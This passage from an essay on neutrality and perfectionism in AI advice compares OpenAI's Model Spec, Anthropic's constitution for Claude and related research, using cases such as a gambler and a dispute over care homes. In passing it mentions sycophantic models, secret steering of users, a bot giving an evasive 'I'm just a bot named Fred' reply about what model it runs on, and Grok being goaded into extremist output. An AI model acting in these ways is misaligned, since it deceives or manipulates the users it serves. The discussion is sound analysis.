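or 50.5%, compared with 55% if the model always gives the majority's answer. The lottery is fairer to the minority, who would otherwise never get the answer they want. But about a quarter of the time, it would give Martin the answer Nora wanted and Nora the answer Martin wanted, which is how their complaints began.

For advice, the choice between the other designs should depend on what information the model has about the user. If Nora has told it what she values, starting from those values respects her judgement more than surveying views she has already rejected. If it has no information about her, describing the range of views is safer than guessing hers.

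### Is political neutrality impossible?

Most public complaints are about politics, where neutrality raises somewhat different problems. A model can favour higher taxes without favouring any idea of a good life. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and gives several reasons why no model can achieve it. Neutrality expresses values such as tolerance. The midpoint between left and right is a political position, and staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can be certain of an action's consequences or of the intentions behind it. Training data and raters can be biased. A model's answers also vary by chance, so it could be neutral on average but slanted in a particular conversation.

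They recommend approximating neutrality instead, and propose eight techniques.

| Applies to | Technique | What it involves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | The model declines to answer | The user gets no help |
| One answer | Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering | Its choice of facts may suggest a view |
| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Answers are long, and weak views may seem as credible as strong ones |
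| One answer | Output transparency | The model labels its answer as biased | The bias can still influence people |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | The model answers consistently, whoever is asking | It can't personalize advice |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's bias | It may reinforce that bias |
| One system | System transparency | The developer explains the model's biases | The biases remain |
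| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among models with different biases | Users may get contradictory or unsafe answers |

Under uniform neutrality, a model would give Martin and Nora the same answer, while under reflective neutrality it would give each an answer that matched their own views. A developer who promises neutrality therefore needs to say which kind it means. Reflective neutrality must not extend to questions of fact, because a model that mirrored a user's false beliefs would be sycophantic.

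The argument for impossibility is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The point about silence is about effects, but a model can treat two sides alike without making them equally successful. Patten takes seriously the worry that a bystander who does nothing to stop a bully is hardly impartial, but that worry doesn't apply to a model that explains both sides' arguments. Because of biased data and random variation, models will sometimes fall short of neutrality, as judges do, but the standard still has meaning. Fisher and colleagues also accept that neutrality of justification may be possible for people who share values such as tolerance. Their argument does show that no answer will look neutral from every point of view.

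The researchers tested how four models from 2024 and early 2025 handled such questions. GPT-4o presented several views in 99.3% of its answers to questions of political opinion, while in about 21% of its answers R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without acknowledging it. The researchers thought a model should directly answer opinion questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o did so in 64.6% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 68.8% and avoided the question in another 16.7%.

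We can't rank the models on this evidence, because GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own, and human checks of a small sample showed only 75% agreement. The researchers chose which response to each kind of question was desirable, and they call those choices subjective. But their choice about human rights is consistent with Dworkin's view that a person can be neutral between ideas of a good life without being neutral about justice.

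### Do honesty and harmlessness favour the left?

Hagendorff (2025) argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that developers can't make a model honest and harmless without making it lean left. Many studies have found this lean in leading models, and it seems to come from the later stages of training rather than from the text base models learn from. Hagendorff says models lean left because developers train them to avoid harm and treat people fairly, which are priorities of the left, while the developers' guidelines leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which conservatives also value. He adds that people on the far right more often deny climate change or the effectiveness of vaccines, so an accurate model will contradict them more often. In his view, researchers who treat the lean as a defect are arguing against the aims of the training.

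The point about honesty is partly right. If one side rejects good evidence more often, an accurate model's answers will contradict that side more often. This is compatible with neutral treatment, because the model applies the same standard of evidence to everyone. Grok's original answer about political violence was an example. But accuracy about vaccines can't explain why a model leans to one side on family duty, which is largely a dispute about values. The evidence may also favour the political right on other questions.

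Hagendorff's argument about harm is much weaker. As with Mill's harm principle, a developer has to decide which losses count before it can say whether its model's advice to Martin or Nora is harmless. If, as Hagendorff reports, developers have left loyalty and tradition out of their guidelines, they could add them, so the lean is at least partly a choice. He also relies on average differences between the left and the right, such as liberals' higher scores for openness and the tendency of left-of-centre governments to reduce inequality. Even if these findings are correct, they don't show that the left's answer to a particular question is less harmful. Hagendorff says that many studies of political bias in models use poor methods, although he thinks enough of them point the same way to establish that the lean exists.

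### Does a principle for states apply to a company?

Rawls's theory of public reason applies to judges, officials and candidates, and as an ideal to citizens when they vote. He says it doesn't apply to the media or to private associations. A religious publisher that sells only books about duty to parents does nobody an injustice. The state is a special case because it makes laws that people have to obey, and because people enter their society by birth and leave it only by death. Nora, by contrast, chose to use the model and can stop today. Patten also thinks that the fairness argument doesn't apply to individuals in the same way as to governments. Fisher and colleagues assert without argument that the abstract principles also apply to AI developers, and they point out that American companies have free-speech rights of their own.

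However, the freedom to leave matters less when the alternatives are similar. A few models serve more than a billion people, and nearly all the models in the Meta survey leaned away from traditional values, so Martin could switch to another company's model and find a similar default. Patten's analysis of government policy suggests how this might harm him without coercion. When a government persuades some people to give up a way of life, that way of life can become more expensive for those who keep it, and the institutions that support it can weaken. If models steadily encouraged families to use care homes, Martin might find fewer relatives and neighbours used to sharing the work of care. This is speculative, and the small effect of covert persuasion in the eight-week experiment suggests that any such change would be slow.

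A company can also show disrespect without coercing anyone. Quong argues that even a subsidy for worthwhile activities can be paternalistic if the government offers it because it doubts that people will choose well. If a company slanted its advice to Nora because it doubted her judgement, she could object for the same reason, even though she was free to ignore the advice.

A company therefore seems to have a weaker duty of neutrality than a state, but the duty grows as the company gains users and as its competitors' models become more like its own. A start-up that offers an openly Catholic model owes its users little neutrality, because they know what they are getting and can easily find something else. A company that offers one model to hundreds of millions of people as a general adviser owes them more. Some companies have adopted neutrality in their own rules, and a 2025 US order required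 it of models that federal agencies buy, but this doesn't settle whether companies owe it to their users. If the leading models came to differ widely in their values, each company would have less reason to keep its model neutral, provided that users knew how the models differed. Fisher and colleagues note that developers don't usually disclose this.

### Is neutrality just another contested value?

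Martin may think a model has already taken Nora's side if it presents duty to parents as one option among several. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, makes a similar point about models that consistently appeal to rights, inclusion and tolerance. He thinks these values may be defensible, but that calling such answers unbiased makes one historical morality the baseline for judging all others. He also warns that a single moderate answer can hide that people fall into several groups with incompatible values.

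A developer can meet part of Martin's complaint by having the model describe his view as he holds it, as an obligation rather than a lifestyle. But the model still wouldn't tell Nora that she has this obligation, and that policy needs a moral defence. Patten's defence is that neutrality is a "downstream" value, which follows from the more basic idea that people should have a fair opportunity to live by their own values. He doesn't claim that this idea is neutral. Quong also accepts that any defence of liberal politics has to start from some moral ideas.

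They start from a moral claim that is much narrower than a theory of how to live. It is roughly that people are free and equal, so an institution that serves all of them needs a good reason to favour some people's way of life over others'. A Catholic and an atheist can each accept this for their own reasons while believing the other is seriously mistaken.

Some people will reject even this narrower claim, and its defenders don't try to be neutral towards them. Patten excludes ideas of the good that are hostile to other people's self-determination, because someone who holds one demands a fair opportunity for himself while denying it to others. Quong thinks neo-Nazis have no protected right to march through the streets claiming that other citizens lack equal standing. A neutral model would therefore have no reason to accommodate the people who goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust.

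Martin's view doesn't deny anyone's equal standing. He can believe Nora is failing her father and still accept that a company shouldn't press his view on her, since the same rule prevents it from pressing her view on him. If he still insists that the model should tell everyone to look after their parents at home, the developer will have to refuse, and it should admit that its reasons are moral.

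## Should a model act on a view of what is good for its users?

A man who bets on football every weekend tells a model to stop mentioning how much he has lost. A neutral developer would not judge whether betting is a good way to spend his time, but following his instruction may still be bad for him. Perfectionism is the view that an institution may promote what is in fact good for people, even when they disagree about it.

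Perfectionists believe that some activities and relationships are good in themselves, whether or not anybody desires or enjoys them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) explains that some perfectionists follow Aristotle and derive these goods from features of human nature, such as our capacity to reason. Others simply list goods, such as friendship and knowledge. Neither group has to believe in a single best life, because a life devoted to friends may be neither better nor worse than one devoted to research. But perfectionists think some ways of living are poor even for people who embrace them.

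### Sher, Raz and Wall

The philosopher George Sher argues in *Beyond Neutrality* (1997) that some traits, activities and ways of treating people really are better than others. He thinks that if governments have no good reason not to promote these, many citizens of a state that stays neutral about them will have worse lives than they could have had. He would keep most of the rights that liberals defend, and he wants governments to promote good lives without trying to maximize them. He also thinks governments may promote the good just as private individuals may. A friend can tell the gambler he is wasting his money, and a company's position is somewhere between a friend's and a state's, so Sher's argument is easy to extend to companies.

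Joseph Raz starts from the value of freedom. He thinks autonomous people are part authors of their own lives, and that this requires real options. A man stuck in a pit with enough food to survive isn't autonomous, because he has only trivial choices. But Raz also thinks autonomy is valuable only when people use it in pursuit of the good. On that view, one more betting site adds nothing of value to the gambler's freedom.

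*Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* concludes that this claim is too strong. Steven Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, defends much of the claim but points out that a person who deliberately turns down a worthless option may be more autonomous for having had it. Wall also discusses the painter Gauguin, who in Bernard Williams's version of the story abandoned his family to paint in Polynesia. Wall thinks this was immoral and Gauguin had no right to do it, but it could still have made Gauguin's own life go better, since a person can pursue something good by bad means.

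Wall, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, has proposed a moderate principle called restricted neutrality. If people in a society follow several ideals of life that can't be ranked by reason, a state that promotes the good should be neutral between those ideals, though it may still favour any of them over a worthless one. Rawls wanted neutrality between all reasonable outlooks, including mistaken ones, whereas Wall's principle protects an outlook only if it is as well supported as its rivals.

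### A correction as evidence

Raz imagines a man who wants to count pebbles on a beach. The man presumably thinks this is worth doing. If it isn't, his desire depends on a mistake, and satisfying it does him no good. Many ordinary desires also depend on beliefs. A gambler may want to place another bet because he believes he is due a win. If we usually want things because we think they are good, then preferences and corrections are evidence of what is good for us, but they aren't conclusive, because the beliefs behind them may be false.

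Wall accepts most of this, but he allows that someone who just wants to count pebbles, without thinking it worthwhile, might benefit from getting what he wants. The argument also appeals to people who aren't perfectionists. If the good is what we would want with better information, then what we want now is still only evidence of it. That evidence can be misleading, as it was for the participants in Cheng's experiments who preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologize.

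How much a correction should count depends on when people tend to object. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of a model's answers about money serve the user badly, and that users object to 80% of the bad answers and 10% of the good ones. After an objection, the probability that the answer was bad is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.8}{0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.1} \approx 0.77$$

Suppose the good answers contain unwelcome news, so that users object to 60% of them. The same calculation then gives 36%, barely more than the original 30%. The gambler's complaint about his losses is probably weak evidence for this reason. Nora's complaint that the model undervalued her job is much stronger evidence, because she knows better than anyone what the job means to her.

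But even if users can be wrong about their own good, it doesn't follow that the developer knows better or is entitled to act on what it knows. Sher himself grants that each person presumably knows his own desires best and cares most about his own satisfaction.

### From information to coercion

A perfectionist government can promote good lives without forcing anyone to live them, for instance by subsidizing art. Raz's chapter *Freedom and Autonomy* (1986) recommends a perfectionism that avoids coercion and maintains the conditions for a variety of good lives, though he allows coercion to prevent harm and, unlike Mill, includes harm to the person coerced. *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* accepts that even moderate state perfectionism relies on indirect coercion, which it considers justified. Subsidies, for example, come from compulsory taxes. A company whose model recommends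 exercise doesn't tax anyone, so the objection about coercion applies to it less.

A model could respond to the gambler in several ways.

| Response | Example | What he can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | It tells him his total losses when he asks whether he can afford a bet | Place the bet, knowing the total |
| Encourage | It suggests a spending limit | Ignore the suggestion |
| Decline to help | It won't write a plan for winning the money back | Write one himself or ask another model |
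| Steer secretly | It leaves betting sites out of its answers without telling him | Find a site elsewhere, if he realizes that the model has left them out |
| Coerce | While managing his bank account, it blocks a payment he has ordered | Pay only after taking back control of the account |

Even the milder responses can seem manipulative. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that when a state deliberately makes some options more or less attractive, it treats people as unable to decide on the merits. Sher replied that every government shapes preferences and incentives, so doing it on purpose need not reduce autonomy further. This reply works fairly well for a model's defaults, because every answer has to mention something first, and the order will influence some users whatever the developer intends. The reply doesn't excuse secret steering, because a developer can always disclose what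 it is doing.

Wall also distinguishes between helping people decide well and guiding them towards more valuable pursuits. Telling the gambler how much he has lost does the first, while suggesting that he take up chess does the second. The first is easier to justify because the developer doesn't need to know which hobby is better.

### Training a model for flourishing

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers train models to support human flourishing as well as to avoid harm. The researchers come from several universities and from companies including Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, though they write in their own names. They compare the proposal to positive psychology, which added the study of what makes lives go well to psychology's older concern with illness.

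Laukkonen and colleagues use "flourishing" to mean physical and mental health, satisfaction with life, meaning and purpose, good character, and close relationships. Philosophers disagree about what makes all of these part of well-being. Some define well-being as pleasure and satisfaction, others as getting what one wants, others as having certain objective goods, and others as developing human capacities and virtues. Laukkonen and colleagues decline to choose among these definitions because they think the elements support each other. Often they do, but betting may give a gambler pleasure and satisfy his desires while doing little for his character or friendships. A developer who trains a model to promote the gambler's flourishing would have to decide how much each element matters.

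The proposed training would begin with tests for qualities the developer wants, such as careful moral reasoning and support for users' well-being. The developer would then select training text with more examples of considerate behaviour and a wider range of ethical traditions, and generate examples where few exist. Later, the model would learn from series of conversations over long periods when to disagree, when to defer, and when to resist a user's momentary wish that conflicts with their stated long-term goals. Its memory would give long-term projects priority over impulsive requests.

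To find out whether this helped, researchers would follow users over time and check whether they became more capable or more dependent. Such studies are slow, so Laukkonen and colleagues suggest using early signs, such as whether users feel more autonomous and competent, and whether they can later do a task without the model. They don't report training a model this way, so we don't yet know whether the early signs would predict better lives.

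Laukkonen and colleagues try to avoid paternalism by distinguishing consented guidance, where users authorize the model to help them act on their own deeper goals, from technocratic imposition, where somebody else defines or enforces those goals. If a gambler asked in January for help saving for a flat, the model can remind him of that goal in March. Without such a request, a reminder would be closer to imposition. Laukkonen and colleagues also accept that some people will want a model that simply follows instructions.

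Consent can't cover the whole proposal, though, because the developer would choose the training text before any user had agreed, and that choice would affect everyone's answers. Laukkonen and colleagues want the underlying models to be as broad and adaptable as possible, which would reduce this problem but not remove it. They also ask when a model may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of longer-term flourishing, but leave the question open.

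Many neutralists could accept a model acting on a view of what is good for its users when those users consent. One version of neutrality described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows the state to promote the good as long as the people under its authority agree. It is harder to decide what a model should do for users who have never said what guidance they want.

### Standards for an assistant's role

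*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* offers an answer that requires less knowledge of the good life. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that these preferences change over time and conflict between situations. Even a model with a single user would therefore have no fixed set of preferences to satisfy. They propose that a model should instead meet standards that suit its social role, and that everyone with a stake in it should negotiate and agree on those standards. People use models for different purposes, so there would be many models with different standards.

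Drawing on this proposal, Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that a tutoring model should follow the professional ethics of teaching and a mediator should be fair and impartial. They also repeat Zhi-Xuan's observation that paid raters already judge answers by criteria such as helpfulness instead of reporting what they personally want. On this reading, a rater who marks down an answer to Nora is judging an assistant's work and doesn't necessarily want Nora to live differently. That makes it easier to justify counting the rating, although the rater's values may still affect what she considers helpful.

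Role standards work well when the role is familiar. A good accountant will tell the gambler about his losses, whatever the accountant thinks of gambling, and won't lecture him about how to spend his weekends. But a general assistant fills many roles at once. When Nora asks about her father, a nurse might focus on his falls, a financial adviser on her pension, and a priest on her duties. If Martin and Nora helped to negotiate the standard, they would disagree about that too. They might still agree on a procedure, such as asking what the father wants before recommending anything.

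### Paternalism and endorsement

Quong would object to much of this. He thinks that a negative judgement about someone's ability to pursue her own interests is at the core of paternalism, and that acting on this judgement treats an adult like a child.

*Paternalism at a Distance* reports the common reply that acting on a well-founded judgement about someone's abilities can hardly be wrong just because the judgement is negative. Volberg (2015) argues in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing* that Quong's definition also makes impossible demands on us if paternalism is a wrong and we have a duty to reduce wrongs. Perfectionists point out that presuming people make mistakes is different from denying that they can run their own lives. A state presumes that some citizens are mistaken whenever it enforces a disputed view of justice.

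The replies are convincing when the judgement is specific and well supported. A model that has the gambler's betting records can reasonably conclude that he underestimates his losses. But a developer who assumes that users in general don't know what is good for them has no comparable evidence about Nora.

A second objection is that guidance can't improve a life unless the person endorses the values behind it. The philosopher Will Kymlicka defends this view. Prayer, for example, does little for someone who sees no point in it. Critics reply that not every good works this way. Someone with no opinion about art may visit a museum because of a tax break and get something out of it. The philosopher Thomas Hurka adds that the objection is weaker when a state only discourages something worthless, because people can still choose among the remaining options for themselves.

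Dworkin gave a more ambitious defence of the endorsement requirement. He thought of a good life as a skilful response to a challenge, and argued that other people can't improve the challenge by simplifying it in advance. His argument counts against a model that removes bad options from its answers without telling the user, but not against one that explains what is wrong with them.

Open advice therefore seems compatible with endorsement, since the user still has to be persuaded. But Velez and colleagues found that a single open conversation with a model can change people's opinions considerably. If a model talks Nora into valuing her career less, her new endorsement is poor evidence that the advice was good for her. Her endorsement would be better evidence if she still agreed after hearing the case for keeping her job.

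### One mistaken view, a billion users

Developers may also be wrong about what is good. Even perfectionists accept that states sometimes hold false beliefs about the good, and that promoting some goods directly can backfire. The encyclopedia entry gives friendship as an example. A model that tried to relieve a user's loneliness could end up replacing her friends. A company may earn more when people use its model more, which gives it a motive to confuse its users' good with its own.

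Some critics go further and say that governments are never competent to promote the good. Perfectionists answer that such governments probably couldn't be trusted to enforce justice either, and that legal rights can limit abuse. The point about legal rights is less reassuring when applied to companies, because courts enforce citizens' rights against the state, while a company can often change what its users are allowed to do. But relying on users' preferences isn't safe either. OpenAI produced a flattering version of GPT-4o partly by following users' ratings.

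A model's mistakes are more serious when it has many users. Suppose any adviser has a 10% chance of holding a mistaken view about how elderly people should live. With 1,000 independent advisers, about 100 will be mistaken, and families who compare the advice they received may discover the problem. If everyone consults the same adviser, there is a 10% chance that everyone gets the mistaken view and a 90% chance that no one does. The expected amount of bad advice is the same in both cases, but people are less likely to notice that advice is bad when everyone receives it.

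Laukkonen and colleagues share this worry. They think that developers can set safety rules centrally to some extent, but that nobody can centrally define the good life because knowledge of it is too dispersed. They imagine a market where different views compete. A parent could buy a set of values for homeschooling from an educational charity and add it to a general model. But many users would probably never choose a set of values, so they would still get the developer's.

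### The gambler, the believer and the care home

Suppose the gambler has lost $4,000 since January, wins $300 on Saturday, and asks the model to explain the rules of a tournament. The model has no reason to mention his losses. But if he then asks whether he can afford to double his stake, it has to mention them to answer properly. A perfectionist will mention the losses because a man who ruins himself has a worse life. A neutralist can mention them because the gambler asked a question of fact, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of betting.

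If he had earlier asked for help saving for a flat, the model would also have to decide which instruction to follow. Wall describes enticing options, which can tempt people into choices they wouldn't have made beforehand. That favours the earlier instruction. But people also have an interest in being able to change their plans, and he may no longer want the flat. The model could ask him, preferably when no match is being played.

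Perfectionists and neutralists disagree about a user who bets if he knows exactly what he has lost, can easily afford it, and has made no plans that betting would upset. A perfectionist developer might still have the model suggest a better way to spend the weekend, while a neutral one would have it leave him alone. The case for leaving him alone seems stronger here, because the benefit is uncertain and millions of other people would get the same unrequested suggestion.

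Suppose Teresa, a Catholic in an unhappy marriage, wants advice within the Church's teaching and tells the model to stop suggesting divorce. A neutral model can give her that advice. A perfectionist who thinks her beliefs are false also has reason to help her, because lasting commitments can be good and a divorce she thought was wrong might not improve her life. The model should still describe the Church's teaching accurately and avoid promising that the marriage will recover.

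Following Mill's discussion of polygamous marriage, Wall distinguishes a life that somebody freely chose from one in which she continues to make her own decisions, and he values the second. He would therefore add the condition that Teresa must be able to withdraw her instruction. If she later asks how divorce works, the model should tell her. If her husband is violent, it should explain how to get to safety. Catholic teaching allows a wife to live apart from a husband who endangers her, so this advice is consistent with her faith. Even if it weren't, both sides would want her to have the information, since she needs to be safe to pursue almost any idea of a good life.

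In the care-home example, a perfectionist can say that looking after a parent and doing work one has built a life around are both real goods, and that reason doesn't rank them. Under restricted neutrality, the developer should then help both Martin and Nora. Wall also argues that people who have invested years in a way of life may need particular options to continue it. His example is a family farmer whom the market is driving out of business. Nora's career and Martin's care for his father may matter to them in this way, so different advice could serve each of them well.

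But Martin's complaint was about what children owe their parents, and Gauguin's story shows that this differs from what makes a child's life go well. Keeping her job could be good for Nora and still wrong her father. Even a perfect theory of what is good for users would not have settled that dispute, and the developer would also have to consider what is good for the two fathers.

In practice, perfectionists and neutralists could agree on most of the model's answers to these requests. Both could have it give the facts that a decision depends on, provide guidance that users have asked for, and let users choose between good ways of life. They would still disagree about whether the model should, without being asked, encourage well-informed people who are harming nobody else to live better.

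## Who decides what a user may change?

OpenAI and Anthropic have written rules that answer some of these questions for their own models, and they train the models to follow them. OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, first released in 2024, and Anthropic's are in a constitution for Claude. The rules include bounds, which limit what a user's corrections may change, and defaults, which apply unless the user asks for something else.

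### The Model Spec's five levels

In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives every rule and instruction one of five levels of authority. If two conflict, the model should follow the one at the higher level.

| Level | Who can change the model's behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody, during a conversation | The model won't write sexual content involving minors |
| System | OpenAI | Some rules vary with the user's age |
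| Developer | A business that builds an app on the model | The assistant in a recipe app won't discuss sport |
| User | The user, by asking explicitly | The model presents contested questions objectively |
| Guideline | The user, with or without asking | The model avoids swearing |

Most root rules prohibit something dangerous or illegal, but one requires fairness, and no saved instruction can change it. In OpenAI's example, the model gives Mike's proof of Pythagoras's theorem five out of five, so it must also give Maria five for an identical proof.

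OpenAI treats objectivity as a default that users and businesses can change. If somebody asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should by default describe the laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a side. But it should say plainly that slavery is wrong if somebody asks whether slavery should be legal. A user can ask for the case for one side of a debate, and the model should generally provide it. A business can also set a viewpoint for its own app. In another of OpenAI's examples, a business tells the model to oppose affirmative action, and the model tells users that it opposes the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that those users may not know about the instruction.

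A model can adapt its tone without an explicit request. A user who asks it to talk like a pirate has implicitly allowed it to swear. The model can also infer what tone a user prefers from their history.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why users must explicitly ask to change the objectivity and truthfulness defaults. These defaults "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", and an explicit instruction keeps the change visible to the user. OpenAI has promised that in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, personalization will never override anything above the guideline level. So if ChatGPT remembers that Nora often complains about one political party, it may match her tone but shouldn't adopt her politics. The small partisan slant in the Princeton audit suggests that the model doesn't always follow this rule. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect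 the Spec, which usually describes behaviour it expects up to three months ahead.

The promise is also less clear than it looks. If Martin tells ChatGPT to remember that he is a conservative, he has given it a fact about himself without asking for conservative answers. If he saves the instruction "answer as a conservative would", he has explicitly asked for them, but a saved instruction is also a form of personalization. The sensible reading is that the promise limits what ChatGPT may infer about users and leaves them free to write such instructions. Otherwise Martin could request a viewpoint in every conversation but couldn't save the request.

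### The October 2026 version

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on 29 October 2026. That version groups the rules under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the earlier text and found the levels of authority essentially unchanged. He also found no change in the red-line principles, which include the promise about personalization.

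Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the update adds a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want. According to Mowshowitz, the model should adjust to a user's history without generalizing too far from it or overriding the details of a request. Where possible, it should use the information silently or work it in naturally.

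That advice is fine for a reading level or a favourite cuisine, since few people want to be told each time that the model remembers they are vegetarian. It is harder to reconcile with the rule against quiet drift. If the model puts Nora's career first in an answer about her father because of what it remembers, and doesn't say so, she can't tell that her history affected the answer and has little reason to correct it. OpenAI could require the model to mention what it remembers whenever a memory changes which values it gives weight to in an answer.

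The new text also addresses paternalism. It lets the model point out that a user might later regret an angry email, but the model mustn't treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision already made. The model could remind the man who bets on football that he is saving for a flat, but it couldn't refuse to help him because it predicts he will one day wish he had stopped.

### OpenAI's argument against judging the social good

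In March 2026, OpenAI said that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue on their own. It wants the models to follow instructions according to how much authority each instruction has, even when some people disagree with the result. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level", and it would rather protect users' autonomy and intellectual freedom. Its models should therefore help someone write a business plan for a tobacco company without first asking for an ethical justification.

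This is a good argument against a model that vets every request, but OpenAI still has to make some moral judgments. Its staff had to decide that the model should be neutral on euthanasia but not on slavery. The company accepts that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on value judgments, which intelligence alone can't settle. It argues that people should be able to read and debate those judgments instead of leaving them to the model.

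Even a rule about respecting users' autonomy can favour one kind of answer. In an OpenAI example similar to the care-home question, a user who is losing interest in a boyfriend asks whether to break up with him. OpenAI says the model should reply that only the user can decide, then ask when the feelings started to change. It counts a plain yes as a violation. By that standard, the model would help Martin and Nora think about their fathers without giving them the recommendation they asked for.

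### What Claude's users may adjust

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment. Under its constitution for Claude, Anthropic sets the outer limits, businesses that build on Claude can adjust its behaviour within those limits, and users can adjust it further within what the businesses allow. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the constitution as a crucial part of training but warns that Claude's answers might not always live up to it.

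A user can ask Claude to swear or to give harsh feedback. She can also ask it to stop suggesting professional help when she discusses personal struggles, as long as nothing indicates that she is at risk. "Stop telling me to see a doctor" is almost exactly this request, and the condition means Claude can agree if the user has a sore knee but not if she hasn't slept for days. Claude should also be more suspicious of a request to relax a safeguard than of a request to be more careful.

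Some limits are absolute. No user can get Claude's help with weapons capable of mass casualties, sexual material involving children, or an illegitimate seizure of extreme power. Anthropic wants honesty to work almost like an absolute limit, though it isn't one. Claude may write fiction or argue a side on request, because nobody takes those statements as its sincere claims. But it shouldn't sincerely assert something it believes is false, even if the user wants to hear it.

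On contested moral and political questions, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who all serve people with very different convictions. By default, Claude should give balanced information, use neutral terms and keep its opinions on subjects such as abortion to itself, though it may acknowledge having them. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so, even if some people dislike the answer.

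### Comparing the two documents

For many requests, the two sets of rules lead to the same behaviour. Both let users change the model's tone, and by default both have the model stay neutral on questions like abortion or euthanasia and rule out white lies. But they treat a user's correction differently. In OpenAI's system, users have the authority to replace a user-level default with an explicit instruction. Anthropic says that a user's adjustment changes the circumstances to which Claude's underlying norms apply, but not the norms themselves. For example, when a user asks for harsh feedback, Claude learns that harshness would be helpful to this person.

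The difference matters most for honesty. OpenAI imagines a business that names its chatbot Fred and doesn't want users to know it runs on GPT-4. If a user asks, OpenAI accepts the answer "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." Anthropic lets a business give Claude another name and have it decline to discuss which model it is, but Claude must never directly deny being Claude. Pretending not to know would probably break Anthropic's rule too. Anthropic's approach is better here because the user asked for a fact and never agreed to receive a false answer.

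OpenAI's levels are easier to test. An outsider can check whether a user's history changes the answer to a contested question, much as the Princeton researchers did. Showing that Claude exercised poor judgment is harder, because two careful readers of the constitution could expect different answers. Relying on judgment also gives Anthropic's own moral views more influence, because the company trains that judgment. OpenAI's warning about adjudicating morality is therefore a reasonable concern about Anthropic's approach.

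Anthropic replies that rigid rules can teach a model the wrong lesson. If it trained Claude to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this didn't help the person, Claude might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. This worry about how training generalizes is plausible, but Anthropic offers it as a reason for its approach, not as an experimental result.

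Mowshowitz thinks the latest Spec has widened the contrast between OpenAI's rules of action and Anthropic's emphasis on character. In one respect, though, the two companies seem to have moved closer, because OpenAI now also wants models to understand human values well enough to handle situations that their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. That is a serious problem for disputes of value, which are usually difficult.

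### The US order on "ideological neutrality"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It applies to language models that federal agencies buy, not to what companies offer the public. It requires these models to be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and to be neutral, nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Its main example of a dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion".

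The order also bars companies from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. This exception resembles OpenAI's rule about explicit requests. An official could still ask for and get the strongest case for or against a tax, but a company that hid an instruction to favour one side would break the order.

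In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. They should obtain documents from each vendor, such as its acceptable use policy and a description of the model, along with a way for users to report answers that violate the principles. The office gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Much of the guidance is about disclosure, which is easier to check than neutrality.

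Disclosure helps users of any politics, but the order's definition of neutrality is one-sided. It names ideas associated with the left as dogma and gives no comparable example from the right. A company that wanted to keep its federal contracts might therefore remove left-wing slant more thoroughly than right-wing slant. Agencies could reduce this risk by testing each model with matched requests from both sides. The order covers only government purchases, but it could also affect ordinary users if companies find it cheaper to train one model for everybody than to keep a separate one for the government.

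### Three tiers for three kinds of decision

OpenAI and Anthropic each set the outer limits on what users may change in their models. Hannah Rose Kirk and three colleagues proposed a different arrangement in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* (2024). Governments would set restrictions that no company or user could lift, such as bans on illegal content. Each company could then add restrictions and requirements for its own product, and users could personalize the model within those limits.

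This proposal is attractive because it gives each decision to someone with a claim to make it. Legislatures already decide which harms the law should prevent, and they answer to voters. A company that wants to sell an assistant for children can add stricter rules without imposing them on everyone. Nora decides how much her career matters in advice about her own life.

But many harms are lawful, and no government is likely to forbid a chatbot from approving of a user who has treated a friend badly, so the company would have to protect the friend. Some governments would also use their power badly. One that banned any favourable mention of homosexuality would be enforcing its own idea of a good life, and a company could comply with the law and still wrong its users. The top tier therefore needs limits, such as respect for basic rights, and the proposal can't supply an authority that every country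 would accept to set them.

### One correction under four sets of rules

Suppose Martin saves this instruction: "Children owe their parents care. Base your advice on that, and stop suggesting care homes." His father then falls twice in a week, and Martin asks how to arrange help at home. The table compares this with a case in which Martin saved nothing and the model inferred his view from earlier conversations. For the US order, suppose also that a federal agency bought the assistant he is using.

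| Rules | Martin saved the instruction | The model inferred his view |
|---|---|---|
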